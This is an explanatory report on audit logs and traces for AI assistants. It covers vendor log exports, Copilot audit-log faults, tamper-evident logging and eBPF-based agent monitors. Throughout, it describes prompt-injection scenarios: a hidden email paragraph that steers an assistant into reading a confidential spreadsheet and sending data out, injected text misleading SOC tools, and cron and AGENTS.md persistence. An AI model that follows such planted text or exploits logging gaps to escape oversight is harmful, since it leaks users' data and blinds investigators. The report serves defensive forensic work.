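OpenAI says new events take minutes to appear in its logs, and Cyberhaven, a data security vendor that reads the same logs, says 99% appear within 30 minutes. A SOC can still investigate with that delay, but it can't use the logs to stop an action that takes a few seconds.

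### Anthropic's two exports

Anthropic offers a Compliance API, which returns the content of conversations, and a separate export that streams events as they happen. The export is based on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending software's logs to a monitoring system. The difference between the two sources matters most for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for multi-step work with a user's files and apps. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a separate product with its own audit records.

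The Compliance API's coverage of Cowork changed during 2026. Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, a third-party guide from early in the year, lists Cowork session content as something Claude's audit logs did not capture. Anthropic had reversed this by August. Its undated announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, offers Enterprise customers session records for both products in a beta. One version of an Anthropic help article still has the beta label and another does not, so it is unclear whether the beta has ended.

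A session record contains prompts, responses, tool activity, a verified user ID, message IDs and timestamps. The announcement excludes some ways of running Claude Code, including its web version and sessions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* lists more covered products, including the Chrome extension and the add-ins for Microsoft 365 and Google Docs. It describes a transcript as the sequence of prompts, responses, tool calls and tool results in one conversation.

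For the supplier example, a transcript would be much more informative than Microsoft's audit record. The analyst could read the email text in one tool result, then find the calls that opened the spreadsheet and fetched the web address. However, Anthropic's *Recuperar mensagens de sessão remota*, the reference page for cloud sessions, states that transcripts leave out images and the model's thinking. The software that requests a transcript can also cap the size of each tool input and result. A low cap could cut off a paragraph hidden at the bottom of a long email, so an investigator should check that setting first.

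According to training material from Anthropic, the company captures transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines only while the Compliance API is on. An organisation that switches the API on after an incident will not get the transcript of the local session it wants to investigate. Only the organisation's Primary Owner can switch it on, so the SOC cannot do so by itself.

The OpenTelemetry export is available on the Team plan as well as Enterprise. An administrator enters the address of the company's collector, and Cowork then sends it an event for each prompt, response, tool result, request to the model and permission decision. An attribute called prompt.id links all the events that follow from one prompt. Anthropic warns that the numbering used to order events restarts when a paused session resumes, so an analyst should sort by time first.

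According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions of the desktop app leave prompt text, responses and tool inputs out of these events by default, but the company can include them through a setting on employees' devices. In the supplier example, the default events would show the analyst that a prompt was sent, but not its text, and that several named tools then ran successfully. Switching on tool details would add the spreadsheet's path and the web address.

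The setting does not apply to sessions that an employee starts on the web or in the mobile app, or to scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. For these, Anthropic exports only metadata. If the finance employee had asked for her summary on her phone, the export would have included neither the path nor the address.

The permission events in this export show whether the user approved a tool call, rejected it, or had settings that let it run automatically. Cowork also has a mode in which a classifier decides, and Anthropic records its verdict as "allow", "block", "no_verdict" or "unavailable". Cowork denies the call in the last two cases. If the employee had clicked to approve the web request, the event would prove that she allowed it, but not that she wanted it or understood where the request came from. Approval is therefore weaker evidence of authority than an instruction in her own prompt.

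### The exports compared

The table compares the exports. "Not stated" means that the relevant source, either Microsoft's page on the audit record or Anthropic's announcement about session records, does not include the information.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | OpenAI Compliance Logs Platform | Anthropic Compliance API, session records | Anthropic OpenTelemetry export for Cowork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
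| Prompt text | In the user's mailbox, outside the audit record | Yes | Yes | If the company turns it on |
| Response text | In the user's mailbox, outside the audit record | Yes | Yes | If the company turns it on |
| Retrieved content | References to items | Output of connected apps | In tool results | File paths, if turned on |
| Tool arguments | No documented field | For connected apps and Codex | Yes | If the company turns them on |
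| Tool results | Success or failure for each item | For connected apps and Codex | Yes, possibly cut short | Success or failure, and duration |
| Approvals | No documented field | For Codex | Not stated | Yes |
| Model version | Fields for name and version, sometimes empty | Model name | Not stated | Model name |
| Reasoning text | No documented field | No field in Elastic's list | Left out | No event for it |
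| Retention | Not stated for Copilot records; company policy for text | 30 days | Not stated | Depends on the company's own storage |
| Delay | Not stated | Minutes, usually under 30 | Not stated | Streamed in real time |
| Plan | Standard audit service | Enterprise or Edu | Enterprise | Team or Enterprise |

A company that runs Cowork would do best to collect both of Anthropic's exports, because the transcript has the retrieved text and the event stream has the approvals. A Copilot customer has to combine the audit record with the stored conversation and the original emails, which may involve three teams. OpenAI's logs take the least work to combine for connected apps, though an analyst still has to match conversation events to app events.

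None of the documented exports includes the model's reasoning, so an analyst can't check whether it referred to the hidden paragraph before the model opened the spreadsheet. Even if it did, that might not be reliable evidence that the paragraph influenced the model. In the fullest of these logs, she could see the paragraph, the call that followed it and the time between them, but she would have to infer whether the paragraph led to the call.

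How long logs are kept can matter as much as what they contain, because companies often learn of a flaw long after an attacker could have used it. Microsoft lists a 180-day retention period for its audit records of other vendors' AI apps, a service it bills separately. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and advises customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously.

Under the current 30-day limit, a customer who heard about ShadowLeak when OpenAI marked it as resolved, on 3 September 2025, could look back only to 4 August unless it had kept its own copies of the logs. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by about 4 August, so nearly all the logs from the period when the attack still worked would already be gone.

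## When the log is incomplete or wrong

A log that covers the right week but has gaps is more likely to mislead an investigator than an expired log, because when a log has expired she knows which weeks are missing. In the supplier example, if the log has no entry for "Supplier accounts.xlsx", the assistant may never have opened the spreadsheet, or it may have done so without being logged.

The table separates four faults that could explain the gap.

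| Fault | In the supplier example | What the analyst may still find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event never recorded | The assistant opens the spreadsheet and no software writes an entry | Traces in other systems |
| Record missing a field | An entry shows that the employee used the assistant at 09:12 but does not name the spreadsheet | The user, the time and an ID that leads to the stored conversation |
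| Record lost in transit or storage | The vendor's software writes a full entry, which never reaches the company's SIEM | The original, if the vendor still has it |
| Record altered afterwards | Someone deletes the entry or changes the file name in it | An older copy |

An analyst who searches the SIEM for the spreadsheet's name would get no result in any of these cases.

### The 2025 Copilot fault

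On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, was testing a product feature that relied on Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records when he noticed that some of the records were wrong. He described the problem in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. If he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, he still got the summary, but the audit record did not name the file as it normally would. The same thing happened even with files he had never opened through Copilot.

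Korman calls the resulting log "empty", which could mean that Copilot wrote no record at all. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that Microsoft captured the event without the file's name. The user's ordinary SharePoint records would not have supplied the name. Korman explains that Microsoft logs a "FileAccessed" event when a user opens a file herself, but logs a Copilot interaction instead when Copilot reads the file for her.

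Korman complained that Microsoft had not published the details, and his post does not identify a cause. Judging by the symptom, the list of files in the record may have depended on the links in the answer, but this is a guess.

One of Korman's examples is that an employee could have used the fault to read files before leaving for a competitor. The fault could also occur by accident, which is how he first encountered it. He concludes that the audit log of any organisation with Copilot licences is probably wrong, but he did not measure how often the fault occurred.

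An outsider might also have been able to exploit the fault. If the supplier's hidden paragraph had included an instruction not to link to the spreadsheet, much like the instruction in EchoLeak's email not to cite that email, the audit record might have omitted the file's name. Korman's post covers only requests from the user, so it does not show whether embedded instructions could have had the same effect.

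### How Microsoft handled the report

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. On 7 July, Microsoft changed the report's status to "reproducing". By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although Microsoft had not told him it was working on a fix. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August.

Korman asked when Microsoft would assign a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft answered that it assigns CVEs "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. But Microsoft had promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Two months before its reply to Korman, it had published one for EchoLeak after fixing that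 flaw on its own servers.

When Korman pointed to the policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated his flaw "important", which is below "critical", so the policy did not require a CVE. In a call on 14 August, it told him it had no plans to notify customers.

Korman accepts that the decision followed Microsoft's policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quoted in its 2024 announcement, recommend a CVE if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. Korman cites companies that rely on the audit log to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They had nothing to install, but they needed to know that a year-old log might be missing file names. His argument is persuasive because an automatic fix protects future records but leaves customers unsure which old ones they can trust.

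The fault was also older than Korman first thought. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had described it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. heise's *AI assistant* suggests that attackers have probably known about it since then, but reports no case of anyone exploiting it. Most of the public detail comes from Korman. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, lists his post as its only report and words its claims as allegations. Bargury's talk is separate evidence that the fault existed.

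### What an investigator can still conclude

Suppose a company discovers that someone leaked a payroll file in spring 2025, and an investigator has to find out whether Copilot read it. She still has the audit records from that period. If one of them names the file, that is still good evidence that Copilot accessed it, because the fault removed file names and there is no sign that it added any.

A record without a file name may mean that the user asked a general question that needed no file, or that Copilot summarised the payroll file without naming it in the record. The conversation can help if the company kept it. If the answer contains payroll figures, Copilot almost certainly read the file or another document with the same figures. The user's permissions also limit which files Copilot could have opened for her. These checks could settle a few cases, but reading thousands of conversations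 would be slow and intrusive.

If the conversations are gone, the value of a silent log depends on who might have read the file. Let *q* be the probability that Copilot's use of a file left no name in the log. If the log never names a file that Copilot did not use, then finding no name changes the odds that Copilot used it as follows:

odds after = odds before × *q*

If the fault happened only by accident and affected 5% of uses (an illustrative figure, since Korman gives no rate), finding no name would cut the odds by a factor of twenty. But an employee who knew about the fault could bring *q* close to 1, and the odds would then barely change. The log is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody read the file casually, but almost no evidence about whether someone read it secretly.

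The investigator also has to decide which months of logs to distrust. Bargury's talk shows that the fault existed by August 2024, and it may have started earlier. Copilot's behaviour changed by 10 July 2025, but the full fix was not due until 17 August, so she should treat the logs from the weeks between as unreliable too.

### Copilot Studio events that never appeared

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a different fault in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent builder. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes administrative events that were listed in Microsoft's documentation but missing from the audit log.

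The researchers created an agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two kinds of Copilot Studio event, one of them for the agent's creation. They waited 24 hours in case the others were late, then searched again. Four documented events were still missing:

- changing how users sign in to the agent
- changing its connection to App Insights, a service that can log the agent's conversations
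- sharing the agent with other people
- publishing a new version.

Together, these gaps could have hidden a serious attack. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, switched off App Insights, published the new version and then questioned the agent anonymously from outside the company. The audit log would have contained none of those changes. It would not have contained the conversation either, because Microsoft writes its usual Copilot interaction record only when the user has signed in. Datadog presents this as a possible attack and does not report that anyone carried it out.

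Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced them, rated the problem "important" and fixed the logging by early October. Datadog then retested and found all four events. It had also reported a fifth, but Microsoft said that one was working as intended and updated its documentation.

In November, Datadog found that the sign-in and App Insights events were missing again. Microsoft said in December that it was preparing another fix for mid-January. After that date, Datadog saw one of the two events some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog published its findings on 10 March and said the two events were still not appearing consistently.

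Both companies could be right if the fault depends on something that differs between Datadog's account and Microsoft's test systems. The history also shows that checking a log once is not enough, since a customer who made the same changes in October and found every event could still have had one missing from the log in November.

For the period without these events, Datadog suggests searching for sign-ins to Copilot Studio, the creation or deletion of agents, and related activity in Microsoft Graph. These records can show who was using Copilot Studio at the time, which gives an investigator people to ask, but not who removed an agent's sign-in requirement.

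### Records lost during storage

Software can also produce a complete record and then fail to save it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured this in a research prototype that checks an AI agent's actions before they reach the operating system. The prototype adds each decision and result as a new line in a single text file. Jing tested it on one Windows 11 computer.

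When actions came one at a time, the file was complete. When several writers added to it at once, some records disappeared:

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing also found 12 torn lines, which are records that reached the file damaged. The prototype skipped damaged lines without warning when it read the file, so a user could have searched the log and not known that part of it was unreadable.

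The fix was to let only one writer use the file at a time, write each record in a single operation, and wait until the data had reached the disk. Jing then tested one, two, four and eight writers, five times each, and found no losses. Each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing also recommends a separate check that counts damaged lines.

These percentages apply only to Jing's prototype and are not an estimate of how many records Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic lose. They show that a log can pass a test with one writer but fail when several write at once.

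Records can also go missing between the vendor and the customer, for example if the customer's collector is offline when the vendor sends them. A SOC can catch some of these losses by comparing the number of records the vendor exported with the number its SIEM received. If the vendor still has the originals, the SOC can download the missing records.

### Protecting records from later changes

An attacker who has manipulated an agent may try to remove the evidence. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source agents that run on users' own systems, using mostly the recommended settings, and tampered with the log files of three. They explain that most such agents write their logs to an ordinary file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

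One defence is append-only storage, which lets records be added but not changed or deleted. Anyone who can remove this restriction can still change the records, so the log should be kept where the agent has no administrative rights.

A second defence, hash chaining, makes changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and it is practically impossible to find a second text with the same value. The logging software calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

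*hₙ* = H(*rₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

Here *rₙ* is the new record, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Suppose record 3 shows the assistant opening the supplier spreadsheet and record 4 shows it requesting the outside address. If someone changes the file name in record 3, the record no longer matches its hash. If they replace that hash as well, record 4 no longer matches its own hash, which was computed from the old one. Deleting record 3 causes the same mismatch at record 4.

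An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can change a record and recalculate every hash after it. They could also delete the last few records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. To prevent this, the logging system can sign the hashes with a key the attacker does not have, or regularly send the latest hash to a separate system.

Hash-chained records of an agent's steps take up little storage and are quick to write. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports measurements from a prototype that writes them. The prototype's records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand would take about half a megabyte. The median time to check and write a record was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of record, and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth.

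However, append-only storage and hash chaining protect a record only once it exists. If Microsoft had chained its audit records in 2025, a Copilot record without a file name would have passed every check, because nobody changed it after Microsoft wrote it. Datadog's missing events would not have broken a chain either, since they were never part of one. A chain reveals a missing record only if the record disappears after joining it, because the remaining records then no longer match.

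An attacker may therefore try to stop the system from creating an accurate record. Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker could steer the agent to a channel that nobody logs, trick a model that writes part of the record into omitting something, or flood the log with events. They recommend that ordinary software write the records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. This makes the records harder to manipulate, but they say unlogged channels and flooding remain open problems.

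### Logs that contain an outsider's text

Even a complete and unaltered log can contain text that an attacker wrote, such as email subjects, attachment names and web addresses. A conventional SIEM rule only compares this text with a pattern. But if a SOC uses a language model to summarise alerts or investigate cases, the model may follow instructions in the text, just as the employee's assistant might.

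Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, studied this risk in digital forensics, where the suspect often controls much of the evidence. They planted text on a device, then had a system based on a language model analyse the device's contents. In separate demonstrations, the text changed the system's reported conclusion, made the system write a file to the analyst's computer, and made it connect to the internet. These were proofs of concept that worked under specific conditions, so they do not show how often the attack would succeed against a commercial SOC tool.

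The planted text can be a false statement rather than an instruction. For example, an email could falsely state that an administrator had approved a transfer, and a model might repeat this as fact. Filters that look for embedded instructions would probably miss the statement because it does not tell the model to do anything. False statements do not always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a study in which comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

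They also describe a "perception gap", where a person and a model can see different things in the same evidence. An analyst who opens the supplier's email would not see the hidden paragraph, but her AI tool would read it in the extracted text. She might then accept a wrong summary because the email looks harmless to her.

More detailed logs increase this risk. Microsoft's audit record has little room for an attacker's text, whereas a transcript from Anthropic or an app log from OpenAI may include the whole payment reminder. The analyst needs that text to find out what the assistant read, but it could also mislead the tool helping her. Hash chaining does not help, because it preserves the attacker's text along with the rest of the log.

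A SOC can limit the damage from planted text by giving its AI tools read-only access to the logs and no way to run commands or contact outside addresses. The text could not then make a tool act on the analyst's computer, but it could still cause a wrong conclusion, so the analyst would need to check the conclusion against the original records.

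## The records needed to reconstruct a request

The logs that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic export each cover part of the supplier request, and an analyst would have to fill the gaps from mailboxes, file histories and proxy logs. An assistant could instead record the information she needs as it works. Developers call this a trace, a linked set of records covering every step in serving one request.

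### What a sufficient trace contains

The software should create an identifier when the request arrives and copy it into every later entry, so that an analyst who finds one entry can retrieve the others. The first entry should record the user's account, the time, the prompt and how the prompt reached the assistant. In SearchLeak, that last field would have shown that the instruction came from a link and that the employee had typed nothing. If an agent started the work on a schedule or on another agent's behalf, the entry should name both the agent and the person whose permissions it used.

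The assistant then gathers its context, and each piece needs its own entry. The entry for the payment reminder would contain the message's ID in the mailbox, the sender, the arrival time, a trust level such as "external", and a hash of the text. The hash should cover the text exactly as the model received it, since the software that extracts text from an email may keep or drop a hidden paragraph.

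Ordinary software should assign the trust level from what it knows about the source, because an attacker can write anything inside the message. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one planted line about a text's origin made a simple check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it fixed the problem. The sender's address isn't always enough, because if a colleague forwards the payment reminder, the sender is internal but the hidden paragraph came from outside.

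Labels are also easy to lose in long sessions. Many assistants replace older material with a summary to free up context. If the summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, a single supplier email makes the whole summary untrusted, and soon almost everything carries the same label. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or recording a source for each claim. Stored memory often has the same problem. In a study they cite, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how it could be used.

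For each model run, the trace needs to include the model's version, the version of the standing instructions, the available tools and an ordered list of the pieces of context. An investigator who wants to repeat the request later needs the same model and instructions, but a vendor may have changed both by then.

The record of each tool call should include its arguments, its results and a link to the model run that produced it. A separate entry should record any rule the software applied, the rule's version and the decision. If a person approved the call, the entry should include what she saw on the screen at the time. The call's effects also need their own entries, because they can differ from what the call requested. For example, a request for one web address may be redirected to another.

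### The supplier request as a trace

The table shows such a trace for the invented example. Every entry also carries the same request identifier, 7c1e. C0 to C14 are the pieces of context, and the last column gives the analyst's question that each entry helps answer.

| Time | Entry | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:12:40.1 | Request: finance employee's account; typed in chat; "Summarise this week's supplier emails" | Why: what she authorised |
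| 09:12:40.2 | C0: standing instructions, version 18; trusted; hash | What it read |
| 09:12:40.9 | C1 to C11: eleven supplier emails, one entry each; message ID, sender, external, hash | What it read |
| 09:12:40.9 | C12: payment reminder; message ID, sender, external, hash | What it read |
| 09:12:41.0 | Model run 1: model version; tools on offer; prompt and C0 to C12 | What it read |
| 09:12:42.3 | Tool call 1, from run 1: open the file matching "supplier accounts" | What it did |
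| 09:12:42.3 | Policy: "user may read file", version 7; allowed; nobody asked for approval | Why: whose permission |
| 09:12:42.6 | Effect: storage service opens "Supplier accounts.xlsx", version 31; storage event ID | What it did |
| 09:12:42.6 | C13: spreadsheet text; internal, confidential; hash | What it read |
| 09:12:42.7 | Model run 2: model version; tools on offer; prompt and C0 to C13 | What it read |
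| 09:12:44.0 | Tool call 2, from run 2: fetch an outside address, given in full | What it did |
| 09:12:44.0 | Policy: "web access", version 3; allowed automatically | Why: whose permission |
| 09:12:44.4 | Effect: connection to the outside server; 412 bytes sent | What it did |
| 09:12:44.4 | C14: text of the web page; external; hash | What it read |
| 09:12:44.5 | Model run 3: model version; tools on offer; prompt and C0 to C14 | What it read |
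| 09:12:46.8 | Response: summary of twelve emails; hash | What it did |

The order of the entries rules out some explanations. The spreadsheet's contents entered the context after tool call 1, so they could not have prompted the assistant to open it. The web page arrived after tool call 2, so it did not prompt either call.

The call's arguments also give clues about which text the model used. If the full outside address appears in the payment reminder and nowhere else in the context, the model almost certainly copied it from there. The words "supplier accounts" are a weaker clue because the genuine supplier's query could also explain them. Even a complete trace does not show which text caused the call.

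The analyst can now also assess the damage, because she has the full address, including any account data the model put into it, and the exact version of the spreadsheet.

### How OpenTelemetry compares

OpenTelemetry, the standard behind Anthropic's event export, has a way to link such entries. It records each operation as a span, with a start and end time, and gives all the spans in one trace the same identifier. Its conventions for generative AI set common field names, so that a SIEM rule can work on records from different products. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the work of an agent. Its conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect assistants to tools, include passing the trace's identifier from the assistant to the tool's server.

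The conventions are unfinished, and all of these pages have the status "Development". In a May blog post, the database company Greptime (2026) said it had found no public date for a stable version and warned that field names could still change. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, the new repository was still in development in late August 2026 and had no official release.

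OpenTelemetry asks developers whose products follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending the old format unless a customer switches to the new one. This keeps existing rules working, but two assistants in the same company may record the same kind of event in different fields.

The larger problem for an investigation is that recording the content is optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* allows software to capture what users type but doesn't require it. The fields for input and output messages, standing instructions, and the arguments and results of tool calls are all opt-in. With the defaults, a trace of the supplier request could show three model runs, two named tools and the number of tokens, but not the text of the emails or the outside address.

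Even with everything switched on, the records would have gaps. Shah and Kathrotia note that the AI conventions have no fields for a source's trust level or the sensitivity of its text. The conventions also have no fields for what a summary left out or how many times an agent has used an approval. A developer can add custom fields for these, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the missing fields matter by running 240 multi-step tasks and planting a fault in half of them, with 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault. One kind was an embedded instruction with a false statement of its source, and another was an approval that the agent reused after its work had been rolled back. Checks on a log modelled on OpenTelemetry's spans caught 28 of the 120 faults and wrongly flagged 42 of the 120 clean runs. With the full set of fields, the checks caught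 118 faults and raised no false alarms. They also identified the step where the fault began in 118 cases, compared with 13 for the OpenTelemetry-style log. Without the fields that link each output to its inputs, the checks identified that step in 58 cases.

The same people designed the fields, chose the faults and built the test system, so the full record was bound to do well. A real attacker might use a method that none of the fields covers. The drop to 58 is more informative than the full record's result because it comes from removing one part of the design. It suggests that a SOC with a limited budget should first ask its vendor for links between inputs and outputs.

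### A proposed audit entry

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, and proposes an audit entry for a single tool call. In its example, a coding agent reads a project's configuration file, and the entry records the user, the model version, the step of the agent's plan, and the tool and its arguments. The entry also includes the policy that allowed the call and that policy's version, trust labels for the inputs and outputs, and the result's size and hash.

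Two of these fields would help with the supplier request. One counts how often the agent has changed its plan since the user approved it, so a plan that grew from "summarise emails" to "open the accounts" would stand out. The other records the time left on the agent's permission to use the tool, which shows whether the call relied on access from an earlier task.

| Part of the trace | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Entry from Chen and colleagues |
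| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the context | Opt-in | No; a hash of the user's intent |
| Source and trust level of each piece | No trust labels | Labels for the inputs, without identifying each piece |
| Model version | Yes | Yes |
| Tool arguments | Opt-in | Yes |
| Tool results | Opt-in | Hash and size |
| Policy decision | No standard field | Yes, with the policy's version |

The weak point of the proposed entry is how it records the context. A label could show that external text had gone into the decision to open the spreadsheet, but twelve supplier emails would all have the same label, so the analyst would also need a list of the pieces of text in the context.

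Chen and colleagues describe their format as an illustration that nobody has tested in production. There is also no established test for such formats. None of the ten benchmarks they reviewed measures whether an agent's actions have a verifiable source or whether its audit log is complete.

These formats have a fairly uncontroversial aim, which is to let an authorised person reconstruct what an agent decided and did. Some guidance for developers calls for further records, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. An assistant can log a plan that the model wrote out and then abandoned, but it has no comparable record of influence, so any value it logged for influence would be an estimate.

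### Linking the trace to operating-system events

When an assistant runs on the employee's own computer, its trace and the EDR record describe the same events differently: the trace has a tool call and its arguments, while EDR has a process ID, a file and a network connection. The assistant can connect the two by recording the process ID of each program it starts. But that program may start others, as in Sysdig's example, where one response led to 64 program launches. The trace would not include programs started this way.

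Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to make this connection without changing the agent. It uses eBPF to run small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. One program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's traffic, and reads the prompt before encryption and the response after decryption. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections.

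AgentSight uses three signals to match the model's responses to the events that follow. It checks whether the agent started the process, directly or through another program. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response. It also searches the response for file names, commands and addresses that appear in the system events. A second language model reads the combined record and assesses whether the agent's behaviour fits its task.

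In the main security test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's README file directed the agent to a web page, where a hidden instruction led the agent to read the computer's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the sequence from the web page to the outgoing data, and the second model gave the case a high attack score. The test was a single staged attack, and the researchers give no detection rate or false alarm rate, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

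A delay can prevent the match. For example, a manipulated agent might write a script and schedule it to run every hour with cron, the Linux scheduler. By the time the script connects to the attacker, the agent may have closed. Cron started the script, so the agent isn't among the script's parent processes, and the half-second window has long passed.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to the file itself. The system also reads the agent's traffic through eBPF, and gives each new prompt a number. When the agent writes a file, a program in the kernel stores the number against that file. Any process that later opens the file, or receives data through a labelled connection, receives the number too. An analyst who finds the scheduler's strange connection can then look up the prompt that led to it.

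AgentLoupe was tested on two attacks. In the scheduler case, it collected 165 log entries and traced the connection back to the request that had created the script. In the other, an agent wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read when they start. A later session read the file and ran a harmless test command in response to an ordinary request. The label on the file linked the two sessions, which would help an investigator find out when an attacker's text entered the system.

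Bao and colleagues say they have not measured how often the labels are wrong. AgentLoupe may miss a link, or label so many files that the labels become useless. To limit the spread, it gives each new prompt a new number with a pointer to the old one. They also argue that AgentSight could not have traced either attack. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work.

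Each team measured how much its system slowed a coding agent, and Bao and colleagues ran AgentSight on their own tasks as well.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, retested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These are averages of three runs in the original test and five in the later one, so small differences mean little. For example, compiling was 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe running and its labels switched off than with no monitoring. An 8% slowdown on a coding task would probably be acceptable on a developer's machine, where most of the time is spent waiting for the model.

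Neither system shows which passage prompted an action. AgentLoupe's number identifies a whole prompt and the model's response to it, so in the supplier example it would lead an analyst to a request containing all twelve emails. AgentLoupe also captures at most about 128 kilobytes at a time, or roughly 33,000 tokens at 4 bytes a token. If the agent sent a longer prompt in one piece, the record would be missing the end of it.

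The biggest limit is that both need administrator access to the machine that carries out the agent's actions. Customers cannot load a program into the kernel of Microsoft's or OpenAI's servers, so only the vendor could use either one to monitor Copilot or Deep Research. If installed on the employee's computer, they could at best read her question and the finished answer as these passed through her browser. The tests also used Linux, so a company whose staff work on Windows or Macs would need a different version even for local agents.

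### What it costs to keep

Suppose a company's employees make 100,000 requests a day, each with a context of 20,000 tokens, and each token takes 4 bytes. Keeping the full text would need

100,000 × 20,000 × 4 bytes = 8 GB a day.

If the company keeps only entries like those in the table, with 30 entries of 200 bytes for each request, it needs

100,000 × 30 × 200 bytes = 0.6 GB a day.

The supplier request has 26 entries, counting each email separately, so 30 is a reasonable allowance. But 200 bytes per entry is a low estimate. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, and at that size the same entries would take about 1.6 GB a day. Over 180 days, the full text would take 1.44 TB and the 200-byte entries would take 108 GB. Either would fit on an ordinary disk, so storage alone is not a reason to discard the text.

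The full text can grow quickly, though. The assistant ran the model three times for the supplier request, and saving the whole context each time would store the twelve emails three times. Storing each piece once, under its hash, and having the entries refer to it takes less space. This saves the most on the standing instructions. If they take up 2,000 of the 20,000 tokens, then 0.8 GB of each day's 8 GB is the same text stored 100,000 times.

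Records of assistants that work by looking at a screen take up far more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand steps produce hundreds of megabytes or more of screenshots.

In line with the Australian guidance on log volumes, a company could send only the short entries to the SIEM and keep the text in cheaper storage.

### When a hash is enough

A company that keeps only the log entries has hashes of the text the model received, but not the text itself. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a copy of the payment reminder matches what the model received, but can't recover the email from the hash. If the employee has deleted the message and the company has no other copy, the entry shows only that the model received some text, and the investigator can't determine what that text was.

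The original email may not be enough either. The hash covers the extracted text, so the investigator has to extract it again in exactly the same way. If a vendor update to the extraction software adds even one space, the hash will differ and it will look as if someone had changed the email. The trace should include the extraction software's version, or the company should keep the extracted text.

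Web pages are the least reliable originals to go back to. An attacker can change a page after the attack, or show one version to an assistant and another to a person. An investigator who visits the address the next day may find a harmless page and have no way to recover what the assistant read. It therefore makes sense to save the full text of outside pages when the assistant reads them.

A plain hash can also let someone confirm a guess about the original text. Someone who suspects that an employee asked "Am I on the redundancy list?" can hash that sentence and search the log for the result. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for the fixed identifiers in their records. A keyed hash combines the value with a secret key, so only someone with the key can test a guess. A company could also use keyed hashes for short prompts, but it would have to keep the key for as long as it might need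 to check the text.

### Privacy and monitoring employees

A full trace records an employee's working day in detail, including what they asked and when, the emails and files the assistant read for them, and personal details about people who have never used the assistant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. In Germany, a works council also has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour.

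Security is a legitimate purpose, but the same trace could show a manager which employees rely heavily on the assistant or start work late. A company can reduce the temptation to monitor staff with it by giving the SOC only the short entries and keeping the text in an encrypted store that needs a case number and a second person's approval to open. It should also log searches of that store. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a similar split, with identifiers in the log and full text under separate access control.

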